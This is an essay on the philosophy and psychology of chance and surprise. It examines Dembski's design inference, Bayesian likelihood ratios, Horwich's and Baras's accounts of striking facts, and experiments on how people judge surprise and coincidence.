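*How Not to Detect Design* (Fitelson, Stephens and Sober, 1999) argues that it is far too easy to come up with a suitable description. Someone with no idea what Caputo did could write down "no Republicans and 41 Democrats", "one Republican and 40 Democrats", and so on, and one of these descriptions would have to fit. Even a statement that is true whatever happens would satisfy the first two requirements. Whether a person can produce a description also depends on their language and on how they go about it, and neither has anything to do with whether Caputo cheated. Fitelson and colleagues hold that the evidence against him is that his results were far more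 probable if he was favouring his party than if he was drawing lots.

In *Another Way to Detect Design?* (Metanexus), Dembski replies that his critics also need classes and do not explain where they get them. Caputo's exact sequence had a probability of about one in two trillion on a fair draw, but so did every other sequence. Dembski is therefore right that anyone who tests the chance hypothesis alone needs a class. The class that matters here is the 42 sequences with at least 40 Democrats, which together had a probability of about one in 50 billion. Dembski's objection is weaker against people who compare two hypotheses, because they can compare how probable each one made the exact sequence.

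By 2005 Dembski had simplified his account, defining a specification as a pattern that is easy to describe but hard to produce by chance. To measure this, he counts the patterns that a given person could describe at least as simply and multiplies that number by the pattern's probability. In poker, "royal flush" and "full house" are equally short descriptions, but only 4 hands fit the first, while 3,744 fit the second. "Four aces and the king of diamonds" fits just one hand but counts as less special than a royal flush, because a description of that length could pick out a vast number of other patterns.

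This is a clear improvement, but it makes the result depend on vocabulary. "Royal flush" is short because poker players gave their best hand a name. People who had never heard of poker would need a much longer description, and players who coined a word for their hand after the deal could make any hand easy to describe. Dembski accepts that his measure depends on a person's background knowledge. As with Kolmogorov complexity, we therefore have to choose the language without regard to the result.

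Dembski and Winston Ewert revised the account again in 2023, drawing more directly on Kolmogorov complexity. The Panda's Thumb's *A philosopher reviews "The Design Inference", 2nd edition* (2026) discusses a critique of this version by the philosopher Joseph Cosgrove. Dembski and Ewert replace computer programs with phrases such as "binds ATP" (ATP is the molecule that supplies cells with energy), but no computer could work out a protein's structure from that phrase. The counting argument relies on each program producing at most one string, whereas a short phrase can fit an enormous number of things, so its shortness does not make them improbable.

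The blogger at The Panda's Thumb adds that a whale whose genes made it grow into the exact shape of a sequoia tree would get a high score, though it would be very badly adapted. The probabilities in the calculation are also unrelated to what natural selection is likely to produce. A simple pattern may be very unlikely to form from parts coming together at random, but this gives us no reason to reject a process that does not combine parts at random.

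### Correcting for the classes we might have chosen

Dembski's multiplication is useful even to people who reject his conclusions about biology. If we choose a class after seeing the result, we should also count the classes that we would have chosen if the result had been different. Suppose there are 1,000 classes that would have impressed us equally, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance that the result falls in at least one of them is no more than the sum of their probabilities:

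1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000

The chance that the outcome falls in at least one of the classes is exactly one in a thousand if no outcome belongs to more than one class. If the classes overlap, the chance is lower, because adding their probabilities counts some outcomes more than once.

Bostrom gives an example of two results that this correction separates. One person wins a lottery with a billion tickets, and another wins three lotteries with a thousand tickets each. Both had one chance in a billion, but only the second win is surprising. Suppose that everyone has one ticket per lottery and that the same thousand people enter all three small ones. Any other triple winner would have impressed us just as much, so we should multiply one in a billion by a thousand, which gives one in a million. For the big lottery we should multiply by a billion, which gives one, because somebody was certain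 to win.

The correction also largely solves the problem of arbitrary classes. We can count the class that contains only our own jumbled sequence, but then we must also count a similar class for every other jumbled sequence, and together these classes cover almost all the possibilities. The table shows the effect on a hundred coin tosses, where each class contains a single sequence.

| Result | When we chose the class | Number of equally impressive classes | Highest possible chance of hitting one |
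|---|---|---|---|
| Jumbled sequence | Before the tosses | 1 | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Jumbled sequence | After the tosses | nearly 2¹⁰⁰ | nearly 1 |
| All heads | After the tosses | 2 (all heads, all tails) | about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| All heads | After the tosses | a trillion | about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

Nobody can list all the classes that would have impressed them, so the number is always a rough estimate. As the last two rows show, the imprecision makes little difference when the class is improbable enough. A hundred heads would be astonishing even if a trillion other sequences were just as remarkable. For less extreme results, the estimate can determine whether the result is surprising. For a class with a probability of one in a million, the corrected figure is at most one in 10,000 if a hundred classes would have impressed us, but it could be as high as one in ten if 100,000 would have.

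We also have to allow for the number of attempts. Dembski imagines a prisoner who will go free after tossing 23 heads in a row. The chance of doing this in any particular 23 tosses is about one in eight million, but a prisoner who tossed a coin every five seconds, eight hours a day, six days a week, would go free after about ten years on average. For a hundred heads in a row, the average wait would be more than 10²⁴ years.

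Counting attempts also requires choosing a class, and it is often unclear which attempts belong in it. In 1998 Dembski proposed that we reject chance only if an event of the same kind would probably never have happened by chance in the whole history of the universe. Fitelson and colleagues ask what "the same kind" means when somebody called Jones wins a lottery with 10,000 tickets. Do we count only lotteries with exactly 10,000 tickets, only those in which the winner bought a single ticket, or only those won by somebody called Jones?

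They also argue that the rule would give the wrong answer even if we could count them. If Jones's lottery were the only one ever held, then under the rule we should conclude that it wasn't fair, simply because Jones won. If there had been a great many lotteries, then under the rule we should attribute the win to chance, even if we had good reason to suspect that Jones's cousin had rigged the draw. The rule fails in both cases because it depends only on how probable the win was in a fair lottery and leaves out how probable it would have been in a rigged one.

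## Why class membership can be evidence against chance

Laplace considers letters on a table that spell *Constantinople*. He concludes that chance did not put them in that order, though he says the order is no less possible than any other. If no language used the word, he writes, we would not suspect any particular cause. Because people do use it, it is "incomparably more probable" that somebody arranged the letters than that chance did.

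The fourteen letters include three Ns, two Os and two Ts, which leaves 14!/(3! × 2! × 2!), or about 3.6 billion, distinguishable arrangements. If someone had laid the letters out blindly, *Constantinople* would have been exactly as probable as *tnoclnpiaesotn*. The two differ only in that someone arranging the letters on purpose would be far more likely to spell the name of the city.

Laplace is therefore comparing chance with a *rival hypothesis* that gives the observed class a higher probability. Dembski's 1998 rule for rejecting chance left out this comparison.

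### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Laplace's sixth principle gives the rule for the comparison. For each possible cause, we multiply the probability that the cause would produce the event by the probability that the cause had beforehand. We then divide by the sum of these products for all the causes. This is Bayes' theorem, and when we compare just two hypotheses, the sum cancels out:

P(R | E) / P(C | E) = [P(R) / P(C)] × [P(E | R) / P(E | C)]

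Here E is the evidence, R the rival hypothesis and C the chance hypothesis, and P(R | E) is the probability of R given E. The first fraction on the right is the *prior odds*, which compare the two hypotheses before we consider the evidence. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Their product is the *posterior odds*, which compare the hypotheses afterwards.

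Laplace considers an urn that holds two balls, at least one of them white. Someone draws a white ball, puts it back, and draws a white ball again. Two white draws are certain if both balls are white and have a probability of 1/4 if only one is, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Laplace treats the two possibilities as equally probable at the start, so the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, which gives a probability of 4/5 that both balls are white.

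The same method works for the letters. Suppose the prior probability that somebody arranged them into a word was 1 in 1,000, and that such a person would choose *Constantinople* 1 time in 10. The probability of getting *Constantinople* by chance is 1 in 3.6 billion, so the likelihood ratio is 1/10 divided by 1/3.6 billion, or about 360 million. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of about 360,000 to 1 that somebody arranged the letters.

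### A dial with a million settings

So far, classes have played no part in the calculation. To see where they come in, imagine a safe with a dial that has 1,000,000 settings, 100 of which open it. Call the class of these settings L. You find the dial at 407,312, which is one of the 100. On the chance hypothesis, somebody spun the dial blindly, so this exact setting had a probability of 1/1,000,000. On the rival hypothesis, somebody wanted to open the safe and did not care which of the 100 settings they used, so it had a probability of 1/100. The likelihood ratio is

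(1/100) / (1/1,000,000) = 10,000

The chance probability of L is 100/1,000,000, or 1/10,000, and the likelihood ratio is its reciprocal, 10,000. In general, if m of the N settings are in L, the chance probability of L is m/N and the likelihood ratio is (1/m)/(1/N) = N/m. So the smaller the class, the more strongly a result inside it favours a hypothesis that someone was aiming at that class.

Now suppose you see only that the safe is open and do not look at the dial. Chance gives this a probability of 1/10,000, and the rival makes it certain, so the ratio is again 10,000. Reading the exact setting adds nothing, because once we know that the dial is somewhere in L, both hypotheses give each of the 100 settings the same probability. The general formula for an exact setting x in L separates the two steps:

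P(x | R) / P(x | C) = [P(L | R) / P(L | C)] × [P(x | L and R) / P(x | L and C)]

The first factor is the evidence from the class, and the second is the further evidence from the exact setting. The second factor equals 1 only if the rival distributes its probability within L the same way chance does.

That condition often fails. The person at the safe might have a favourite among the 100 settings and use it half the time, or use only even numbers. The table shows what happens, assuming 50 of the 100 settings are even.

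| Rival hypothesis | Setting found | Its probability on the rival | Ratio from the exact setting | Ratio from "the safe is open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference within L | Any member | 1/100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Uses a favourite half the time | The favourite | 1/2 | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Uses a favourite half the time | Another member | 1/198 | about 5,050 | 10,000 |
| Uses only even settings | An even member | 1/50 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
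| Uses only even settings | An odd member | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

In the last row, the open safe seems to strongly support the rival, but the exact setting refutes the rival. The coarse description is still correct, since 10,000 is the average of the exact ratios over the 100 settings. But anyone who has read the dial knows more than that the safe is open, and should use that information. Coarse-graining is harmless only when the omitted details would not help distinguish the hypotheses.

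Even with a likelihood ratio of 10,000, whether chance is the better explanation depends on how probable the alternative was beforehand. If there was one chance in a thousand that somebody was trying to open the safe, the odds that somebody was become about 10 to 1. If there was only one chance in a million, perhaps because the safe stood in a sealed room, the probability rises only to about one in a hundred, and chance remains much the better explanation.

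### Aiming at exactly this result

A sceptic may object that this reasoning works for any setting. Suppose the dial stands at 629,085, which doesn't open the safe. Somebody might have been aiming for exactly that number. On that hypothesis the result was certain, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000,000, a hundred times the ratio for the person who wanted to open the safe.

The ratio is correct, and the hypothesis does become a million times more probable relative to chance, but it started out extremely improbable. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that somebody was aiming at a single exact setting, and we have no reason to expect one target more than another. That probability is divided equally among a million hypotheses, one for each setting, so each starts at one in a billion. When we see 629,085, the hypothesis about that setting rises to one in a thousand and the other 999,999 fall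 to zero, so their total probability is still one in a thousand.

If someone was aiming at a setting, but we have no idea which, the probability that it was 629,085 is 1/1,000,000. The probability of getting 629,085 by chance is the same, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result is not evidence that someone was aiming.

The same answer works for classes drawn arbitrarily around the result. About 10⁴³⁸ different classes of 100 settings contain 629,085, and for each, the hypothesis that someone was aiming at that class has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If we spread our prior probability evenly over all possible classes of 100 settings, the result again doesn't support the general claim that someone was aiming at one of them. The class of settings that open the safe is different because people are much more likely to aim at it than at 100 settings with nothing in common.

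Targets are rarely all equally likely. If people who choose an exact setting choose 123,456 one time in fifty, finding the dial there has a likelihood ratio of 20,000 in favour of someone having chosen it. Since the probabilities of all the settings must add up to one, a hypothesis that makes some settings more likely than chance does must make others less likely, so dull results are often weak evidence *for* chance.

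A die might be loaded so that one unknown face comes up half the time and each of the others a tenth of the time. Ten fives in a row are about 9,800 times as probable with this die as with a fair one, while the jumbled sequence 1642346124 is nearly five times as probable with the fair die. Both sequences are equally probable if the die is fair, but the first is evidence that it is loaded and the second is evidence that it is fair.

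Baras (2019), in *A strike against a striking principle*, uses the same reasoning to explain why we suspect a trick when a monkey types "My name is Curious George" but not when it types gibberish. An omnipotent demon with a liking for that particular string of gibberish would make it very probable, but such a demon is so improbable that it remains improbable even after we see the string. We also have no reason to think that a monkey not typing at random would be more likely to produce this string than another.

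We do not need to know exactly how the rival would work. Baras considers a coin that lands HTHTHT… for a hundred tosses. Nobody knows of a mechanism that makes coins alternate, but we can give some small probability to the vague hypothesis that something is constraining the coin or that someone is manipulating it. After the tosses, we should think it more likely than not that the coin is not ordinary if

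P(E | not C) / P(E | C) > P(C) / P(not C)

where C now says that the coin and the tosses are ordinary. Suppose we were a million times more confident in C than in its denial. Since P(E | C) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the condition holds as long as P(E | not C) is more than about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. It would be enough if one in a trillion trillion of the ways in which the tosses might not be ordinary led to exact alternation. This is such a low bar that even a very vague suspicion clears it.

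This suggests a better test of whether a class is relevant than how small or orderly it is. Membership of a class counts against chance to the extent that reasonably probable rival explanations make its members more likely than chance does. To avoid fitting the class to the result, we must not raise a rival's prior probability after seeing a result that it makes more likely.

### Horwich's account

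In his 1982 book *Probability and Evidence*, Paul Horwich based a definition of surprise on the same comparison while arguing that a theory deserves no extra credit for correctly predicting something surprising. He proposed that an improbable result is surprising only if it makes us much less confident about the circumstances that made it seem improbable. He said this happens when an "initially implausible" alternative view of the circumstances would make the result highly probable.

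In *Surprising User-Friendliness*, Berkovski (2002) applies this definition to a monkey that types either "I want a banana" or "tyue ojn48 iwl;". Both have fifteen characters and are equally improbable if the monkey hits keys at random. The first surprises us because it undermines our assumption that the monkey doesn't understand language and nobody has rigged the keyboard. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of random typing falls sharply when P(R)P(E | R) is much greater than P(C)P(E | C).

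Berkovski then raises a difficulty he credits to the philosopher Roger White. If we rule out a rigged keyboard, the only rival explanation left is that monkeys understand human language. That is wildly implausible, yet the sentence seems as surprising as ever. Berkovski concludes that how surprising a result is depends little on how implausible the rival explanation is.

This goes too far if we are interested in evidence, because a "wildly implausible" explanation can still be much more probable than a fluke. On a keyboard with fifty keys, fifteen random keystrokes have about 3 × 10²⁵ possible results. Suppose the probability that the monkey understands language is one in a trillion, and the probability that it would then type exactly this sentence is one in a million. The probability of both is 10⁻¹⁸, about 30 million times the probability of typing the sentence at random. We therefore have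 to compare the implausibility of the rival explanation with the improbability of getting the result by chance.

*Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?* points out that Horwich's definition combines two ideas. On the first, which Baras calls *disconfirmation*, a result is striking if it is improbable and casts serious doubt on our beliefs about the circumstances. On the second, *competing hypothesis*, a result is striking if it is improbable and a rival hypothesis would make it probable. Horwich told Baras in private correspondence that the first was his official account, and that a competing hypothesis was only one way of satisfying it. Later philosophers have adopted both.

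Baras gives numbers to show that a result can cast serious doubt on an assumption even when the alternative also makes the result improbable. In the first example, we start with a probability of 0.9 that the circumstances are as we assumed, and the result lowers this to 0.5. Suppose the result had an overall probability of 0.001. Then its probability was only 0.005 if our assumption was false, but this is nine times its probability if the assumption was true, which is why the result casts so much doubt on the assumption.

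In the second case, a rival with a prior probability of 0.001 gives the result a probability of 0.9, and the result's overall probability was 0.01. The rival's probability rises to 0.09, so our confidence in the original assumption falls only from 0.999 to 0.91. We should still be fairly confident that the rival is false, even though it predicts the result very well.

### Surprise when no rival is left

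George Schlesinger, whose own account relies on improbable types, objected that Horwich's definition counts too few outcomes as surprising. If an oracle told you that a die was fair, this would rule out every rival hypothesis, so on Horwich's definition ten fives in a row wouldn't be surprising, though they would still astonish most people. In *A Surprise for Horwich*, Harker (2012) also argues that the definition misses important features of surprise.

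Baras replies that this objection concerns the feeling of surprise, not the evidence, which in such a case still points to chance. The odds formula gives the same result, because if every rival to chance has prior odds of zero, no likelihood ratio can raise them.

He defends Horwich's idea as an account of evidence but gives it up as an account of what feels surprising. His reply also helps explain why the oracle example is so hard to imagine properly. Without an oracle, even a careful inspection leaves some doubt. Suppose that after inspecting a die we think there is one chance in a million that it is loaded to land on five every time. Ten fives in a row are about 60 million times more probable if the die is loaded this way than if it is fair, so after seeing them the odds are about 60 to 1 that it is loaded. The feeling that ten fives still need explaining may partly reflect a sensible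 reluctance to believe that we have ruled out every alternative to chance.

Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead* opens with a run of 92 heads. Guildenstern suggests some unsettling explanations, then decides that no single toss should surprise anybody, since each coin is as likely to land heads as tails. *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* defends him and argues, against Schlesinger and Harker, that the run is not surprising.

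If there is any doubt that the coin is fair, Guildenstern's toss-by-toss reasoning cannot remove the evidence against fairness, whether or not it is right about surprise. Each head is twice as probable with a two-headed coin as with a fair one. One head is weak evidence, but after 92 heads the likelihood ratio is 2⁹², or about 5 × 10²⁷.

### Baras's objections to both readings

Baras defends Horwich's idea against Schlesinger and Harker but rejects both readings for other reasons. He argues against the *striking principle*, the claim that some facts are striking and that this gives us an independent reason to doubt any theory on which they have no explanation.

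Baras objects that disconfirmation gets the order of reasons backwards. On a natural view, he says, ten fives make us doubt that the die is fair because they would be a coincidence if it were, and we have reason to think that they are not a coincidence. But then we doubt the die because the fives call for explanation, so we cannot also say that they call for explanation because they make us doubt the die.

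The problem affects arguments that start from a striking fact. For example, Hartry Field argues against mathematical Platonism, the view that mathematical facts exist independently of our minds. He says that if Platonism were true, the close match between these facts and mathematicians' beliefs would be too striking to leave unexplained, and he thinks Platonists cannot explain it. If "striking" means "casts doubt on our assumptions", Field has to show that the match casts doubt on something before he can call it striking.

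Likelihood ratios can explain why ten fives make us doubt that the die is fair. A reasonably plausible alternative would make that result far more probable. This explanation does not rely on the fives being striking, but accepting it means giving up the striking principle, since strikingness is then no longer an independent reason for doubt.

The competing-hypothesis reading has a problem because competing hypotheses are too easy to find. If ten rolls of a die give 3535353535, that result would be probable if a magician controlled the die and liked that sequence. But 1642346124 would be just as probable if the magician liked that one instead. The same is true of any sequence, so every sequence would be striking. We therefore need to restrict which competing hypotheses count.

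Horwich does this by requiring that the rival's initial probability not be negligible. Baras finds that the most natural way of putting numbers to this requirement makes it impossible to satisfy. Suppose that a result is improbable if its probability is below 0.001, a rival is non-negligible if its probability is above 0.01, and a rival makes the result probable if it gives it a probability above 0.2. The overall probability of the result must be at least the probability that the rival is true and produces the result:

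P(E) ≥ P(R) × P(E | R)

With these numbers, P(E | R) must be below 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, so no rival can make the result probable enough. The problem is less serious if we require only that the result be improbable in the *assumed* circumstances, as Harker does, because a plausible rival may then raise its overall probability. It also helps to read "negligible" as relative to the result's improbability, as in the monkey case.

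Baras's deeper objection is that, even with the numbers repaired, we can reach the account's correct answer without asking whether the result was striking. If a rival explanation has a prior probability of 0.01 and gives the result a probability of 0.9, and the result's overall probability is 0.01, Bayes' theorem raises the explanation's probability to 0.9. We then have good reason to believe that the result has an explanation, because we have good reason to believe this particular one. Baras suggests that Laplace believed this all along.

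The philosopher Joshua Schechter suggested counting only *salient* rivals, even if their probability is negligible. If you put a tooth under your pillow and find a coin in its place, the tooth fairy is a salient explanation even if you are sure she doesn't exist. Baras objects that Schechter doesn't explain what makes a hypothesis salient. If salience means only that the hypothesis comes to mind, it depends on a person's psychology, which has no bearing on the evidence.

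He adds that a salient hypothesis can still be extremely improbable. Suppose twelve rolls of a die give 613251436253 while everyone is thinking about a demon who loves that sequence, and the demon's prior probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Twelve rolls have about 2.2 billion possible results, so even if the demon would make this one certain, seeing it would raise the demon's probability only to about 2 × 10⁻⁹¹. It would be absurd to conclude that the sequence probably has an explanation.

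Another suggestion, from Harker, is to count only rivals we might reasonably expect to discover. Baras replies that if the die that rolled 3535353535 then fell into the ocean, we could no longer expect to find out what was wrong with it, but the sequence would be just as striking.

### What work is left for the class

These objections raise the question of whether we need classes at all once we have specified the rival hypotheses and their priors. In one sense, we don't. The calculation for a dial at 407,312 needs only the prior odds and the probability of that setting on each hypothesis. We would reach the same posterior odds from these numbers without knowing that the setting opens the safe. How we grouped the settings would also make no difference, as long as we used the exact setting as our evidence.

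In *A strike against a striking principle*, Baras applies this point to the examples philosophers use to support the striking principle. If two people called John and Judy keep turning up at the same cafés and museums all year, we infer that they are probably in a relationship, because that would make the coincidence much more likely. If pebbles on a shore in Alaska lie in similar rings, we infer that some natural process arranged them, even if we don't know which. Ordinary principles of probability justify both inferences, so Baras sees no need for an extra principle about striking facts. He notes that Yoaav Isaacs and John Hawthorne made a similar suggestion in 2018, when they described talk of facts that cry out for explanation as a potentially confusing way to express "coarse grained facts about probabilities".

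But to do the calculation, we have to estimate how likely a coin that isn't ordinary is to land HTHTHT… for a hundred tosses. We do this by thinking about kinds of results, such as constant runs, alternation and coded messages, and judging how likely an unknown mechanism or a prankster would be to produce each kind, because nobody can consider 2¹⁰⁰ sequences one by one. The class may therefore have determined one of the numbers used in the final calculation, even though the class itself does not appear there.

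In a review of *Calling for Explanation*, Bhogal doubts that we can make these judgements without relying on a sense of what is striking. That sense may already have shaped our record of which patterns had explanations. Bhogal also holds that finding the best explanation of some data involves judging which features of the data most need explaining.

Baras admits that he can't always say what justifies our expectations. But he thinks inferring a special principle of strikingness from this gap would be like inferring that a god exists because scientists can't yet explain everything. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the gap as proof of the principle, but it doesn't tell us how to choose priors when we have little relevant experience. In those cases, the dispute over which classes matter becomes a dispute over which rival hypotheses deserve a substantial prior.

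The standard Bayesian method is also limited when nobody has thought of a plausible rival hypothesis, because a hypothesis needs a prior probability before evidence can raise it. Baras suggests that a result might still cast doubt on our assumptions by giving us reason to expect that a plausible rival will turn up. We can try to represent this with a catch-all hypothesis, "something else is going on", but this makes no definite prediction. To estimate how probable it makes a result, we have to judge whether results of that kind tend to have causes we haven't thought of, and two people who sort results into kinds differently may put very different numbers into the same formula.

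## What people find surprising and when surprise is fitting

The way people sort results into kinds affects even their judgements of probability. In 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about a survey of all the families with six children in a city. In 72 of these families, the boys and girls were born in the exact order GBGBBG. People were asked to estimate how many families had the order BGBBBB. The two orders are about equally likely, so the best answer is about 72, but 75 of the 92 people who answered gave a lower number, and the median answer was 30.

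The mistake makes sense if people were comparing classes. Of the 64 possible orders, 20 have three children of each sex and only six have five boys and a girl. Someone who confused an exact order with its class would answer 72 × 6/20, or about 22. But the number of boys can't be the whole explanation, because people also thought BBBGGG was rarer than GBBGBG. Kahneman and Tversky later reported that people likewise thought the coin sequence HHHTTT was less likely than HTHTTH. People seem to separate orderly sequences from messy ones, as Laplace said, and then judge a single sequence by how common its class is.

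Experience with coins may encourage this. HHHH and HHHT are equally likely in any four tosses, but in twenty tosses HHHT appears at least once about 75% of the time and HHHH only about 48%, because runs of four heads can overlap and so tend to cluster. This doesn't excuse the answers about families, because each family has only one order of births.

### Spotting the real lottery ticket

People can also be right to prefer messy sequences when the question is instead which sequence chance produced. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, bought two randomly generated tickets for the Irish lottery, which draws six numbers from 45. They mixed each ticket with four sequences that a computer had generated and selected for being unusually patterned. One real ticket was 2, 8, 11, 19, 23, 38, and one of the fakes was of the type 14, 15, 18, 19, 20, 22. They asked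 130 students to rank the five sequences in each set by how likely each was to be the real ticket, without telling them where the fakes came from. The students ranked the real ticket first 64% of the time in one set and 66% in the other, when guessing would have given 20%.

Every set of six numbers has the same chance of being drawn, about one in 8.15 million, so the students can't have used that chance to tell the sequences apart. Their preference worked only because the four fakes were unusually orderly, and it would not have helped if those had been ordinary random tickets too. The students also ranked the sequences by how likely they seemed, not by how surprising, and the experimenters deliberately avoided the word "surprise".

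The link with surprise comes from the theory that Maguire and colleagues were testing, on which we are surprised when we find a pattern where our model of the situation implies that there should be only noise. They measure the surprise of a result x as

log₂(1/P(x)) − C(x | P)

The first term is the number of bits needed to record x if the chance model P is right. The second is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, given P, which is a form of Kolmogorov complexity. Thirty tosses take 30 bits to record. If an 18-bit program could print thirty heads, that result would score 12, while a jumbled result that no program shorter than about 30 bits could print would score about zero.

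The formula also covers surprise at disorder. After 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, most people would be more surprised by 86 than by 8, because they expect the numbers to keep rising by one. Under a model that makes this pattern likely, the sequence ending in 86 has a very low probability, so the first term is large, while most of the sequence is still easy to describe.

A rival theory by Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti measures surprise by how far a result changes our beliefs. Maguire and colleagues object that some results catch our attention without changing our beliefs, such as an odometer showing 66,666 km or a cloud shaped like a dog. They suggest that people first detect a pattern and only then work out whether it has a cause. In 2009 the Bulgarian lottery drew the same six numbers twice in a row. Officials insisted that manipulation was impossible, but a commission investigated anyway.

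This theory explains surprise by both the size of an outcome's class and a suspected cause other than chance. Chance rarely produces patterned results, and people notice them because other processes produce them more often.

### Contrast and explanation

Karl Halvor Teigen and Gideon Keren proposed in 2003 that surprise depends on the contrast between what happens and what we expected instead. Maguire, Maguire and Keane, in *Making Sense of Surprise* (2011), describe one of Teigen and Keren's experiments, about a 5,000-metre race with two laps to go. Some participants read that a runner called Erik was in a bunch with all the other runners. The rest read that Erik was second, behind a single leader and far ahead of everyone else. The second group rated Erik's chance of winning higher, at 37.4% on average against 14.1%, but said that a win would be slightly *more* surprising, at 4.16 against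 3.96 on a five-point scale. If surprise simply followed improbability, they should have found a win clearly less surprising.

The contrast hypothesis explains this only if people treat the other runners as separate possibilities. Suppose the bunch has seven runners with equal chances. If we count each runner separately, Weaver's surprise index for Erik's win is 1. In the race with a clear leader, it is about 1.4 if we ignore the stragglers, which fits the ratings. But if we divide the bunched race into "Erik wins" and "someone else wins", the index rises to about 5.4, and Erik's win should be far more surprising in the bunched race, contrary to the ratings.

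Sometimes people do group the alternatives together. In one of Maguire and colleagues' stories, Sarah knocks on her parents' front door. Either parent might open it, so neither is much more likely than not to do so, yet a stranger answering seems just as surprising as it would if only one parent could have answered. When the experimenters asked what would probably happen next, most participants wrote that one of her parents would open the door.

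Maguire and colleagues think that surprise reflects how hard it is to fit an event into our understanding of the situation. In their first experiment, 84 students judged how likely it was to rain the next day and how surprised they would be if it did. One description said only that it rains one day a week, and another gave a forecast of high pressure and clear, sunny weather. The experimenters excluded 23 students whose answers suggested they had misunderstood the weekly frequency. The others gave rain almost the same probability in both cases, 15% and 16%, but rated their surprise at 2.6 out of 7 after the first description and 5.2 after the second.

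Neither class size nor a numerical contrast between "rain" and "no rain" can explain that difference, since both outcomes had nearly the same probabilities each time. The experimenters admit that the contrast hypothesis might still explain it if people expect sunshine only when given the forecast.

In a second experiment, 52 students read 16 everyday stories, including one in which Anna sets her alarm for 7 a.m. before a job interview. Unexpected outcomes, such as the alarm failing to ring, had an average surprise rating of 4.95. The average fell to 4.46 when the outcome included a cause, such as a power cut during the night, while adding an irrelevant detail made no significant difference. This is the clearest evidence that class size doesn't fully explain how surprised people feel. Adding a cause made the class smaller, since only some nights with a silent alarm also have a power cut, but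 students rated the outcome as less surprising.

In a third experiment, with 95 students, those who first wrote down a possible explanation were about as surprised by the unexpected outcomes as those who did not (4.84 and 5.01). Students who read the most common of these explanations as part of the story were less surprised (3.97). Maguire and colleagues conclude that people need to be confident about the cause for it to lower their surprise. Whether writing an explanation is enough is not settled, because other experiments have found that it does lower surprise, at least compared with answering comprehension questions.

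This is all consistent with Horwich's idea that a result is surprising when it makes us doubt our assumptions. Suspecting a cause can make us wonder what is going on, and learning the actual cause can stop us wondering.

A fourth experiment directly tested whether surprise depends on contrast, calculated as the probability of the expected outcome minus that of the unexpected one. A hundred students rated either the surprise or the probability of outcomes in the same 16 stories. Surprise was higher for outcomes rated less probable (a correlation of −0.52), but its correlation with contrast was only 0.30 and not statistically significant. With just 32 outcomes, the experiment can't rule out an effect of contrast.

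This result favours the view that surprise depends on the probability people *believe* an outcome has. In 15 of the 16 stories, students thought the unexpected outcome was more probable with a cause than on its own, which is mathematically impossible. Their average estimates were 24% with the cause and 15% without it. Their surprise followed these mistaken estimates rather than the real sizes of the classes.

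### Coincidences that happen to you

The same coincidence can surprise one person much more than another. Earlier evidence had shown that people who read about other people's coincidences are not very surprised, apparently because they see each as one of many events that could have happened. They seemed to find their own coincidences more surprising. *Judgment of coincidences* (Falk, 1989) explored this difference, which many psychologists have since regarded as a bias.

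Readers who think of everything that could have happened to anybody are in effect correcting for classes chosen after the result. People who experience a coincidence may think only of that particular event, which is far less probable than *some* coincidence happening to *someone*. If so, Falk's finding supports the idea that class size matters, but people use a narrower class when the coincidence is their own.

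Baras and Na'aman defend the participants. A coincidence in your own life usually matters more to you than one in a stranger's, so they think it can deserve more surprise even if the two are equally improbable. They also cite a 1997 experiment by Guido Gendolla in which people read about a student who failed an exam. Those who read that the exam was important to the student expected the student to be more surprised.

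This is a good defence if Falk's participants were describing an emotion that the coincidence deserved. But if they were estimating how improbable it was, caring about it would not make their estimates more accurate. Baras and Na'aman point out that such questionnaires don't seem to specify whether people should say how surprised they *would* be or *should* be.

### One lottery win, five ways

Baras and Na'aman propose that surprise is fitting if, and to the extent that, a fact is both fittingly unexpected and significant to the person. A fact is fittingly unexpected if the person does not expect it and has no good reason to. They do not require the fact to be improbable, because a mathematical truth has a probability of one and can still be surprising. One example comes from the Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Its numbers, written as the decimals 0.01,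 0.001, 0.0002, 0.00003, 0.000005, 0.0000008 and so on, add up to exactly 1/89.

They use variations of a single event to show how significance affects surprise. John and Lisa Robinson from Tennessee win $533 million in a lottery at odds of one in 292 million. To strangers, this is no more surprising than learning that a tree has 10,581 leaves. Nobody could have expected either fact, but neither matters to strangers.

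If you are a close friend of the Robinsons, their win should surprise you greatly, because it affects people you care about. It can also surprise strangers if it is morally important. For example, Baras and Na'aman imagine that the couple had promised the money to COVID-19 vaccine research, which then succeeded.

In another version, Nostradamus predicted centuries ago that a couple with the Robinsons' names would win this exact sum. The win is then surprising because it gives us reason to revise our beliefs about what humans can do. Finally, suppose that the Robinsons won on their 53rd anniversary with the 533rd ticket they had ever bought, filled out at 5:33 p.m. Even if the coincidence has no other significance, Baras and Na'aman think it deserves surprise for its aesthetic quality, as a striking symmetry does.

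The last case is less clear. The prize could instead have matched the Robinsons' ages, their house number, the date, or the details of any other winner. We should not expect this particular coincidence, but it is less obvious that we should be surprised to find *some* striking coincidence if we search through enough lottery winners. Baras and Na'aman's own requirement that the fact be unexpected seems to need the same correction as before.

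### Does significance replace the small class?

Baras and Na'aman refine their account in response to a possible counterexample. You buy most of the tickets in a thousand-ticket lottery, and ticket 822, one of yours, wins. You had no reason to expect that particular ticket to win, and it wins you a lot of money, so the account seems to imply that you should be surprised, even though you should have expected to win.

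They reply that significance is comparative. You care that one of your tickets won instead of somebody else's, but not which of yours it was. Similarly, if you would enjoy every dish at a restaurant equally and in the same way, today's dish should not surprise you, even if the restaurant promises "a new surprise" every day.

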